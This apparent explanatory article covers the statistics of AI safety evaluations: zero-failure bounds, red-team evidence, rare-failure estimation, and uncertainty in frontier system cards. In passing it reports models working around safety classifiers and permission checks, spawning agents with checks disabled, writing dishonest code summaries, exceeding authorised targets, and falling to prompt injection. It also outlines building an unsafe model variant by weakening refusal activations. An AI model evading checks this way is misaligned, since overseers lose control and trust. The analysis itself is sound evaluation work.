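| 10 | 40% | 10% | 76% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 36% |

All of these figures are correct, but a reader can't interpret the relative drop without knowing how many attempts per prompt the developer allowed. Testing with one attempt suits ordinary users, while allowing many may be more realistic for a determined attacker.

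A reader also can't convert between them using the average failure rate alone. If a model always fails on 20% of prompts and never on the others, trying each prompt 49 times still produces at least one failure on only 20% of prompts. If it has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt at every prompt, 49 attempts produce at least one failure on almost 100% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested two models under different settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts varied greatly.

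The MLCommons benchmark avoids this mistake by averaging over all attacked responses instead of counting a prompt as failed when any one of the 11 techniques succeeds. If the techniques worked independently, counting prompts that way would have raised the overall failure rate from 18.65% to about 90%.

The second condition concerns graders and prompts. Graders can make different mistakes on different models, and some supposedly harmful prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten prompts about political activities from a widely cited study and checked them against the OpenAI policy they were meant to test. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two.

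They also warn against comparing success rates between types of harm, because nobody has made the prompts equally difficult. This applies to the MLCommons hazards too, where the baseline rates of 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content may depend more on the 24 prompts chosen for each than on which hazard the models handle better. Comparing rates before and after the jailbreak within one hazard is sounder, because the underlying requests are the same.

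Comparisons between releases are even weaker. The average gap was 19.8 points in the previous version of the benchmark and 7.57 in the new one, a relative drop of 62%. Maple and colleagues warn that this isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and grader all changed. The three smaller models in the new release had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure. The overall average is lower because the five larger models had an average gap close to zero.

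## When no failures are seen after a fix: tests for rare harms

Suppose a model fails 10 times in 1,000 trials, and after a fix it doesn't fail once in another 1,000. The relative drop is 100%, but the fixed model could still fail. The log-ratio formula can't give an interval because it would divide by zero, and the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point, 100%.

The exact method from the vaccine trial still works. If the fix multiplies the failure rate by ρ, the chance that all x failures come from the old version is 1 / (1 + ρ)^x. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest ρ that the data allow:

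ρ = 20^(1/x) − 1.

With 10 failures before the fix and none after, ρ is 0.35, so the data support a drop of at least 65%. This is a one-sided 95% bound. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, prefer one-sided bounds for a zero count because a failure rate can't be lower than zero. The lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is a 55% drop.

### The rule of three

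The developer may also want to know how often the fixed model could still fail. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering et al. (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever colleagues reported a complication rate of zero.

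Dividing 0.3% by the baseline rate of 1% suggests a drop of at least 70%. The exact method gives 65% because it also allows for chance error in the baseline.

Seeing no failures in a small test may not rule out that the failure rate has risen. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent for medical scans that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one.

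Winkler and colleagues think the rule is too crude because doctors already know roughly how risky such agents are. With a prior centred on the old agent's rate, their 95% limit for the new one is 0.11%. But when the count is zero, the limit depends heavily on the prior. Even two supposedly uninformative standard priors give different limits, 1.8% and about 1.1%. An informative prior also suits a doctor choosing between two agents better than a developer testing its own fix, because the developer's prior would include the belief that the fix works.

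They also point out that an upper limit isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose a developer sees no failures in 1,000 tests and uses the 0.3% upper limit as the baseline for the next version. If that version fails 3 times in 1,000, the failure rate seems not to have changed, although the count rose from 0 to 3.

### How many baseline failures a large drop requires

Solving the formula for x gives the number of baseline failures a developer needs to support a given drop, when there are as many trials after the fix as before and they produce no failures: x = ln 20 / ln(1 + ρ).

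| Drop to support | Minimum baseline failures | Trials in each condition if 1% fail at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Any drop at all | 5 | 500 |
| 50% | 8 | 800 |
| 90% | 32 | 3,200 |
| 99% | 302 | About 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,998 | About 300,000 |

For large drops, the minimum number of failures needed before the fix is close to 3 divided by the share of failures that may remain, as in the rule of three. To support a claim that a fix removes 99% of failures, a developer therefore needs about 300 failures before the fix, and more if the fixed model fails even once.

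It is often less work to run extra trials only on the fixed model. If it doesn't fail in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on ρ falls to a tenth of what it was, and the same 10 baseline failures support a drop of at least 96.5%.

### Adding half a failure

Many analysts deal with a zero by adding 0.5 to every count of failures and successes, after which the log-ratio formula works. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* describes 0.5 as the most common correction in pooled medical trials. But there is no strong reason to add 0.5 instead of some other number, and the choice largely determines the answer:

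| Added to each count | Estimated drop | One-sided 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | −84% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 49% |
| 1 | 91% | 49% |
| Nothing (exact method) | 100% | 65% |

With no failures after the fix, the added constant c is the whole numerator, so the ratio is c / (10 + c). A smaller c makes the estimated drop larger. It also widens the interval, because the formula treats c as a count of failures, and small counts have large relative errors.

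Möller and Ahrenfeldt criticise the correction for this reason, and because half an event has no clear meaning. They compared other methods on a study with 10 events among 10,000 people in one group and none among 10,000 in the other. Across these methods, the lower limit for the drop ranged from 22% to over 99%. The highest values came from a Bayesian regression that they advise treating with caution. Without it, the range was 22% to 70%. A developer who reports a limit after a zero count should therefore name the method.

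### How much a clean result can change a belief

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much we should learn when the testers fail. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between the hypotheses of elevated risk and acceptable risk, under a fixed testing budget.

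Suppose the failure rate is p if the risk is elevated and r × p if it is acceptable. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds of elevated risk should be multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

The closer Λ is to 1, the less the result shows. If 520 prompts produce no failures and the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who started at 50% would still think there was a 43% chance that the risk was elevated.

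For the fix at the start of this section, the 1,000 clean trials cut the odds that the failure rate is still 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 150, which is strong evidence that the fix had some effect. But they cut the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.01% by a factor of only 2.5, so they are weak evidence about whether the fix removed 90% of failures or 99%.

Kaur calculates how many clean trials different standards of evidence require when r is a half. The first row is the rule of three in its exact form:

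| Standard | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of missing the failures entirely | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of elevated risk fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of elevated risk fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur then compares eight widely used test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% failure rate. At a 0.1% failure rate, a model would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time, and even the largest suite, with 2,100 items, is too small. At 0.001%, that suite would need to be over 140 times as large. If 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, a test with no failures can't even halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because nobody has good estimates.

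Comparing two models is harder than showing that one is safe. If the baseline model fails on 1% of prompts, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit uses only the number of items in each suite and applies the same assumed failure rates to all of them. As Kaur acknowledges, the smallest and largest suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The broad conclusion still holds, because no plausible correction would make hundreds of prompts enough when hundreds of thousands are needed.

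Kaur claims that at a 1% failure rate, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is weaker than it sounds. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence that the rate is below 1%, and zero failures is naturally stronger evidence of the same thing. Kaur notes this reversal but still presents the comparison as a case of clean results outweighing failures. For 520 prompts, a clean run outweighs a failure that points the other way only at failure rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

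### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose AdvBench's prompts came in families of ten, with one template per family. In a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, a correlation of 0.1 within families raises the chance of missing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% to 2.6%. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 22%, at which point the suite would no longer be adequate even for frequent harms.

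The test prompts must also resemble the ones that matter, because seeing no failures on one kind of prompt sets no limit on the failure rate for another kind without some further assumption. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This difference matters less if the concern is deliberate attackers, whose prompts may look more like the test prompts.

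The most important assumption is that the failure rate during testing is as low as the rate the developer worries about, but skilled testers can raise the rate during testing. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds of danger ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a 0.1% failure rate. If the campaign instead succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, an unsuccessful one cuts the odds by only a third. These rates are invented, and measuring them requires running the campaign on a model known to be dangerous and another known to be acceptable. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as one trial, because the tester adapts each prompt to the last answer.

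Testing the parts of a system separately may not lower the limit on its harm rate by much. Suppose harm occurs only if a model gives a bad answer and a filter misses it, and each part passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If the parts fail independently, multiplying their limits of 0.3% gives a limit of about 9 in a million for the system. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a limit that doesn't assume independence, 3 divided by the total number of tests. Here that is 0.15%, half the limit for one part.

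### Estimating rare rates without waiting for failures

A developer with access to a model's internal workings can estimate a rare failure rate with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and correct for how much more likely the unsafe version was than the original to give them.

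If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x), the unsafe version gives it with probability q(x), and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from k answers is

(1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers to a prompt are harmful, compared with 1 in 10 of the unsafe version's. Suppose also that each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, we expect 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. We would need about half a million answers from the original model to get 50 harmful ones. In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate less precise.

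Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by partly removing, as the model answers, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. This makes the model less likely to refuse. Removing too much produces answers that the original model would almost never give, so they also blend in the original's word probabilities or let the original take over after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

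They tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. First they sampled 10,000 answers to each request by brute force:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | At least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
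| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 1,000 answers per request, importance sampling estimates mostly matched these brute-force rates. The method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and the gains were largest where the behaviour was rarest.

However, the comparison doesn't test the method at very low rates. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers. Brute force finds none 37% of the time when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and more often at lower rates. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is usually left out, and when it is included, its brute-force rate is at least ten times too high. Even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 give an exact interval of 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The experiments therefore can't confirm an estimate such as 5 in a trillion, which the method gave for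 one request to Phi-4.

Importance sampling is right on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low without any warning. If half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version almost never gives, most runs will miss them and produce an estimate of about half the true rate.

The grader's mistakes also matter more for rare failures. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers, then after 10,000 attempts at each request it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even from a perfectly safe model. The grader here seems to have been better than that, since it flagged none of Olmo's answers to 82% of requests. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, their rate for Olmo could be at most about 1 in 50,000, though other models' answers may be harder to grade.

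Developers can also estimate rare rates without seeing inside a model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits a rare event into several more common ones. The method draws random prompts, keeps the ones that produce the worst answers, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the worst 10%, the final group represents 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, of the original distribution. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the method needs a score that rises gradually, and they tested it only on overlong and repetitive answers. They also warn that the results don't estimate failure rates in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution.

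### Extrapolating to prompts nobody has tested

A failure rate for one prompt may not apply to a rewording of it. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, none meant as a jailbreak, the estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the rate for one request went from 1 in a million to 19%. A fix that seems to remove every failure on the original wording may leave many on other wordings.

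They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst failure rate among the other 70%. From the 30%, they estimated F(t), the share of prompts whose failure rate is at most t. The chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above t is then 1 − F(t)^n. The predictions were good, but the test was fairly easy because a random split would put rewrites of nearly every request in both groups. The formula also assumes that new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. And because F is estimated from observed rates, the method can't predict a failure rate higher than the highest already seen.

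Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go further by using extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size. They fit a curve to the riskiest test prompts and extend it to the much larger number of prompts that users will send. This works only if the test prompts resemble future ones and the sample already reaches the part of the distribution where the theory holds. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic to meet the first condition. They leave it to later work to check the second and to add uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. A curve fitted to earlier prompts could not predict a new jailbreak that spreads after launch, because the jailbreak would break the first condition.

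### A billion responses a day

A fix can remove nearly all failures and still leave many on a large service. The table assumes a billion responses a day and a true relative drop of 99%. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Failure rate before | Failures a day before | Failures a day after | Clean trials needed to confirm the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
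| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 30 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 | 3 billion |

In the last row, the developer would need as many trials without a failure as the service produces responses in three days. Even with an average of one failure a day, the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%.

A fix can be good even if some failures remain. In the middle row, the fix prevents 9,900 failures a day and leaves 100. If each failure does a similar amount of harm, such as giving one person bad medical advice, the fix removes 99% of the harm. The remaining 100 failures are a reason to look for another fix to add to this one.

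The fix helps less if a single failure can cause a catastrophe. With 100 failures a day instead of 10,000, at least one is still almost certain. The risk then depends on who gets the harmful answer and how many attempts it takes. If the fix cuts an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.01% per attempt, the average number of attempts needed rises from 100 to 10,000. That is a real obstacle if the service blocks accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests, but a minor one if the attacker can automate the attempts undetected.

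## How frontier model reports state uncertainty

When AI developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that describes their safety tests and the decisions they based on them. System cards have room for confidence intervals and paired tests, and some developers have begun to include them. But many headline results are still just a pair of percentages or a single ratio, so readers have to work out for themselves how much chance could have affected the results.

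### Seven headline comparisons

The Opus 4 result below comes from the 2025 card in which Anthropic also reported its uplift trial. The three results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, come from OpenAI's card and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that announced the model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog for engineering teams, picked out the two Fable 5 results from Anthropic's 319-page card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the Mythos 5.2 figures from Anthropic's November card. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.)

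| Result | Baseline | Baseline figure | New figure | Relative change | Sample size given beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 with extra safeguards: harmful responses | Opus 4 without them | 1.57% ± 0.30 | 1.24% ± 0.27 | 21% drop | Tens of thousands of prompts |
| Fable 5: successful prompt injections in coding | Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | 0.41% | 80% drop | 200 attempts per scenario |
| Fable 5: dishonest summaries of its code | Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% | 4.6% | 93% drop | — |
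| Mythos 5.2: working days needed to reproduce a report without the model | Opus 5.5 | 8.4 | 15 | 1.8 times | — |
| GPT-6 Astra: successful prompt injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 0.21% | 94% drop | — |
| GPT-6 Astra: going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 0% | 100% drop | — |
| GPT-6 Astra: flags for more serious misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | — | — | About 50% drop | Over 54,000 tasks |

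A dash means that no figure stands beside the result, though the full document may contain one.

Developers commonly name the baseline and give both rates, so readers can calculate the relative change. OpenAI didn't do this for its 2025 estimates of mental health failures in real use. Developers report margins of error less often, and in this table only the Opus 4 result has them. That result is also the only clearly paired comparison, because Anthropic reran prompts with the safeguards on. OpenAI seems to have run both of its models on the same 54,000 tasks, which would make that comparison paired too.

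A rate of 0% means little without a sample size. If OpenAI ran each model 25 times, and one failed 12 times while the other never failed, the results would support a drop of at least 72%, by the exact method for zero counts. With 500 runs each, 240 failures against none would support a drop of at least 98.7%. The announcement says GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its production safeguards, so the comparison is fair only if Astra did too. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a sensible warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

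The width of the interval around "roughly half as many flags" depends on the number of flags, so running 54,000 tasks doesn't make the estimate precise. If Sol received 200 flags and Astra 100, the unpaired interval for the drop runs from 36% to 61%. If they received 20 and 10, it runs from −7% to 77%.

Attempts within one scenario are not independent, which makes the Fable 5 prompt injection result less certain. Suppose the test had 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each, or 8,000 attempts per model. If the attempts were independent, the interval for the 80% drop would run from 71% to 86%. A correlation of only 0.05 between attempts in the same scenario would widen the interval to between 32% and 94%.

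The two Fable 5 results also have different baselines, Opus 4.8 for prompt injection and Sonnet 4.6 for honesty. Much of the 93% drop in dishonest summaries could therefore predate Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 had already cut the rate to 6%, Fable 5's rate would be only 23% lower than Opus 4.8's.

The working days for Mythos 5.2 are graders' estimates of how long experts would have needed without the model, so the ratio of 1.8 compares two guesses about something that didn't happen. Anthropic also asked the 16 participants in each of two scenarios, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The Wilson intervals are 57% to 93% and 64% to 97%, and they should be wider if people on the same team influenced each other's answers. Anthropic also says that no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is a useful absolute figure.

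### What some reports do well

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a 95% confidence interval for each refusal rate on fixed jailbreak prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of its training data, so the test partly measures whether the training carries over to new attacks. For attackers that adapt to the model's answers, OpenAI plots the model's success against the number of attempts, counting a success only if the model withstands all of them. This prevents the mistake Chouldechova and colleagues found, where researchers compared one attempt with the best of 392.

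Anthropic's margins for Opus 4 also seem careful. The overall rate of harmless responses is the average of the rates in standard and extended thinking modes, which have margins of 0.40 and 0.26 points. If the errors in the two modes were independent, the overall margin would be half of √(0.40² + 0.26²), or 0.24, but Anthropic gives 0.30. The margin should be larger than 0.24 if the model answered the same prompts in both modes and tended to fail on the same ones, so Anthropic probably allowed for this. However, neither the table nor the text around it explains what the ± means.

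In a test of 42 hard software problems, Anthropic averaged each model's score over 10 runs. Opus 4 solved 16.6 problems on average, or 40%, and the threshold for concern was 50%. Repeated runs reduce the chance variation in the model's answers but don't add problems. If Opus 4 had the same chance of solving every problem, the 420 attempts would give a margin of error of 5 points. If it always solved the same ones, the margin would be 15 points, and its success rate on a larger set of similar problems could be above 50%.

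Another good practice is to decide which tests count towards a danger threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts these tests in a separate section from "additional informational assessments", which makes it harder to give a test more weight because its result was convenient. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test that asks the model to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 20 points if the 21 results were independent, and about 34 points if results from the same academic always went the same way. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right with margins this wide.

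Anthropic was similarly careful with a test of whether its September 2026 model, Mythos 5.1, could run an online influence campaign. A version without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a danger threshold. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets.

Developers are less careful when they report that nothing changed. In the same card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's factual accuracy score as slightly below its predecessor's but "within error bars". OpenAI's summary of the GPT-6.2 card describes the new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Claims like these need a non-inferiority test, because almost any two models will look similar on a small evaluation.

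### What an error bar shows

Error bars on charts of AI results don't always mean the same thing. A bar that extends one standard error either side of an estimate contains the true value about 68% of the time. A 95% confidence interval is almost twice as wide. Arawjo (2026) argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies mostly plot standard errors, while readers treat the ends of the bars as near-certain limits.

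Error bars are often unlabeled or unclearly labeled. Google DeepMind gave standard errors for the accuracy of a multi-agent mathematics system, while Scale AI calls the margins on its leaderboard only a "range". Anthropic described some recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which, as Arawjo notes, could mean a standard error or an interval at any confidence level. Anthropic also seems, from this wording, to have resampled the model's attempts at each problem but kept the problems fixed. Error bars computed that way leave out the error from the choice of problems, which Miller recommends including.

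The only charts Arawjo found with clearly labelled 95% intervals were METR's, which show how long a task models can complete. The jailbreak table in the GPT-6 Astra card is also well labelled. Academic researchers have the same problem as companies. Arawjo cites a survey of 445 AI benchmark papers, of which only 16% ran any statistical test.

Even correct bars don't settle whether two models differ. Suppose both scores have the same standard error. The standard error of the difference is then √2, or 1.41, times as large, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when the scores are 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77 standard errors apart. Standard-error bars separate well before that distance, and 95% intervals separate only well beyond it:

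| What the chart shows | Distance between the scores, in standard errors | P value |
|---|---|---|
| One-standard-error bars just touch | 2 | 0.16 |
| Nothing in particular | 2.77 | 0.05 |
| 95% intervals just touch | 3.92 | 0.006 |

When the standard-error bars of two results don't overlap, the difference could still easily be chance. Requiring a gap between 95% intervals instead will miss real differences, which is how the capability check in Anthropic's study of automated researchers could count a 13-point loss as a pass.

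Overlapping margins of error are even less informative when the comparison is paired. Opus 4 gave harmless responses 98.43% of the time without the extra safeguards and 98.76% with them. With margins of 0.30 and 0.27 points, the ranges overlap, and an unpaired calculation can't rule out zero difference. But Anthropic says it reran the biology prompts and the safeguards blocked every harmful response to them. If no other responses changed, about 33 in every 10,000 prompts went from harmful to harmless and none went the other way, a pattern that chance explains very poorly.

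Arawjo would like error bars to fade out gradually instead of ending sharply, since readers tend to treat the end of a bar as a hard cutoff. That would help with single estimates. For a comparison between two models, plotting the difference with its own 95% interval would be simpler.

### A 20% threshold and two models

The Opus 4 card also includes a decision based on a small sample. Anthropic wanted to know whether its models could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In one test, which METR designed, the model has to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. A run counts as a success if the program's F1 score is at least 80%. (F1 is high only if the program finds most of the duplicates and flags few lines that aren't duplicates.) Anthropic set the threshold for concern at a success rate of 20%.

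| Model | Successes | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 46 | 33% | 21% to 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 29 | 28% | 15% to 46% |

Anthropic reported that both models scored above the 20% threshold. Their observed rates did, but only Opus 4's interval lies entirely above it. If Sonnet 4's true rate were exactly 20%, it would still succeed at least 8 times in 29 runs about 21% of the time. Opus 4's result is only slightly stronger. A model with a true rate of 20% would match it 3% of the time, and by the exact Clopper-Pearson method, Opus 4's interval starts at 19.5%, just under the threshold.

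The lower limit matters for proving that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic had designed the test to rule the ability out, which depends on the upper limit, because the whole interval has to be below 20%, as with the threshold in the uplift trial. To meet that requirement, Opus 4 could have succeeded in at most 3 of 46 runs, and Sonnet 4 in at most 1 of 29. Both models succeeded far more often, so the difference between their lower limits did not affect the decision. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use the test to rule anything out, which was the right decision for both models.

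The cut-off for success adds some uncertainty that the intervals don't include. Opus 4's median F1 score was 76.2%, which means many of its runs narrowly failed. With a cut-off of 76% instead of 80%, its success rate would have been at least 50%.

A developer who claims that a safeguard works should also use the least favourable limit, usually the lower one in this case. Suppose a filter is supposed to block at least 95% of attacks, and it blocks 97 of 100 in a test. The Wilson interval runs from 92% to 99%, so the test hasn't shown that the filter meets its target. If the interval for a 60% relative drop runs from 11% to 82%, the developer can be confident of a drop of at least 11%, but not of 60%.

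Whether a ratio crosses a threshold can also depend on which estimate is used. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Suppose a company had promised extra precautions once the factor reached 2. The central estimate would be just under that threshold and the upper figure well over it. A company that wanted to rule out the danger would have to use the upper figure. Mowshowitz's summary gives no probability for that figure, so it could be the end of a 95% interval or a much looser guess.

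### A hallucination rate with a moving denominator

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. This means that, of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined to answer the rest. Many readers would take the rate to mean that 59% of all its answers were false.

The share of all questions that the model got wrong depends on how many it got right. A rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to 30% of all questions if the model answered half of them correctly, but only 12% if it answered 80% correctly.

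The denominator shrinks as a model learns more, so a better model can have a worse rate. Here are two invented models that answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Not correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| Model B | 700 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 67% |

Model B gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Model A, but its hallucination rate is higher. A larger test wouldn't change this, because the 95% intervals (46% to 54% for A and 61% to 72% for B) are already well apart. They correctly show that B guesses on a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right.

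A single model's rate can also get worse when the model improves. If A learned the answers to 100 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changed, its rate would rise from 50% to 60%. If it instead started declining 100 questions it can answer, its rate would fall to 43%.

The measure is useful, though, because a rate based on all questions mixes up how much a model knows with how it behaves when it doesn't know. A model that knows 95% of the answers and confidently makes up the rest is wrong on only 5% of all questions. Its hallucination rate of 100% shows that it never admits ignorance, which a user who asks something obscure needs to know.

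The measure is imperfect even for this purpose because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model lacks the knowledge to answer 300 questions, guesses on 200 of them and gets 50 right. It guessed on 67% of the 300, but its hallucination rate is 150 out of 250, or 60%. The questions also differ between models. The 300 that B didn't answer correctly may be harder, or more likely to lead to guesses, than the 600 that A didn't answer correctly.

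One alternative is a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Model A's net score would be 100 and model B's 500. But a net score isn't enough on its own, as Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor shows. The new model declined fewer questions, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and Anthropic reports that its net accuracy was slightly lower. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A student checking trivia might prefer the new model, while a doctor checking a dose might not. Anthropic describes both changes as well as the net result. With the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, readers could calculate the measure that suits them.

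The unit in the denominator can also make a rate look small. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If a task takes 200 completions and the cases are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion means that almost 2% of tasks contain a case.

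### The case for leaving intervals out

Developers could reply that no release depends on one percentage, and that they lean towards caution when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several versions from different stages of training and used the highest score on each test. Best-of-many bias makes the model look more dangerous here, so the error is on the safe side.

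Reporting the best score among several versions of a model partly substitutes for an upper limit. If six equally capable versions take a test, the best score will on average be about 1.3 standard errors above their true ability, whereas a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors. This only helps with tests of dangerous abilities. Even there, a developer can justify a missing interval as precaution only if it then applies the stricter safeguards. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with the less strict safeguards, and a decision like that needs evidence that the risk is low. A claim that a new model is safer than the old one also needs evidence.

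Developers also draw on many kinds of evidence, such as expert testing and staff surveys. Opus 4.5 roughly reached the benchmark scores at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could. By the exact form of the rule of three, up to 15% of such users might still think it could. For Opus 4, Anthropic had asked only four researchers. All four said no, but the limit was 53%, which is above Anthropic's 50% threshold. Both limits assume that the employees were a random sample with no reason to favour either answer.

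Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if their errors are independent, but anyone combining them needs the margins of error to know how much weight each deserves. Mowshowitz writes that these assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes", but concedes that most of the resulting decisions are good. Mowshowitz also asks what score would have triggered the next biological threshold for Mythos 5.2. The question is fair, because a threshold protects against wishful thinking only if the developer sets it before seeing the results.

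The developers' best argument is that the main source of error is often something other than chance. On a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, 19% below the older Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Its ability was unlikely to have fallen that much, since it was generally the stronger model, and Anthropic suspected that prompts tuned for Sonnet 3.7 were part of the cause. A confidence interval would not have revealed this. OpenAI also had to correct GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had set up the test wrongly.

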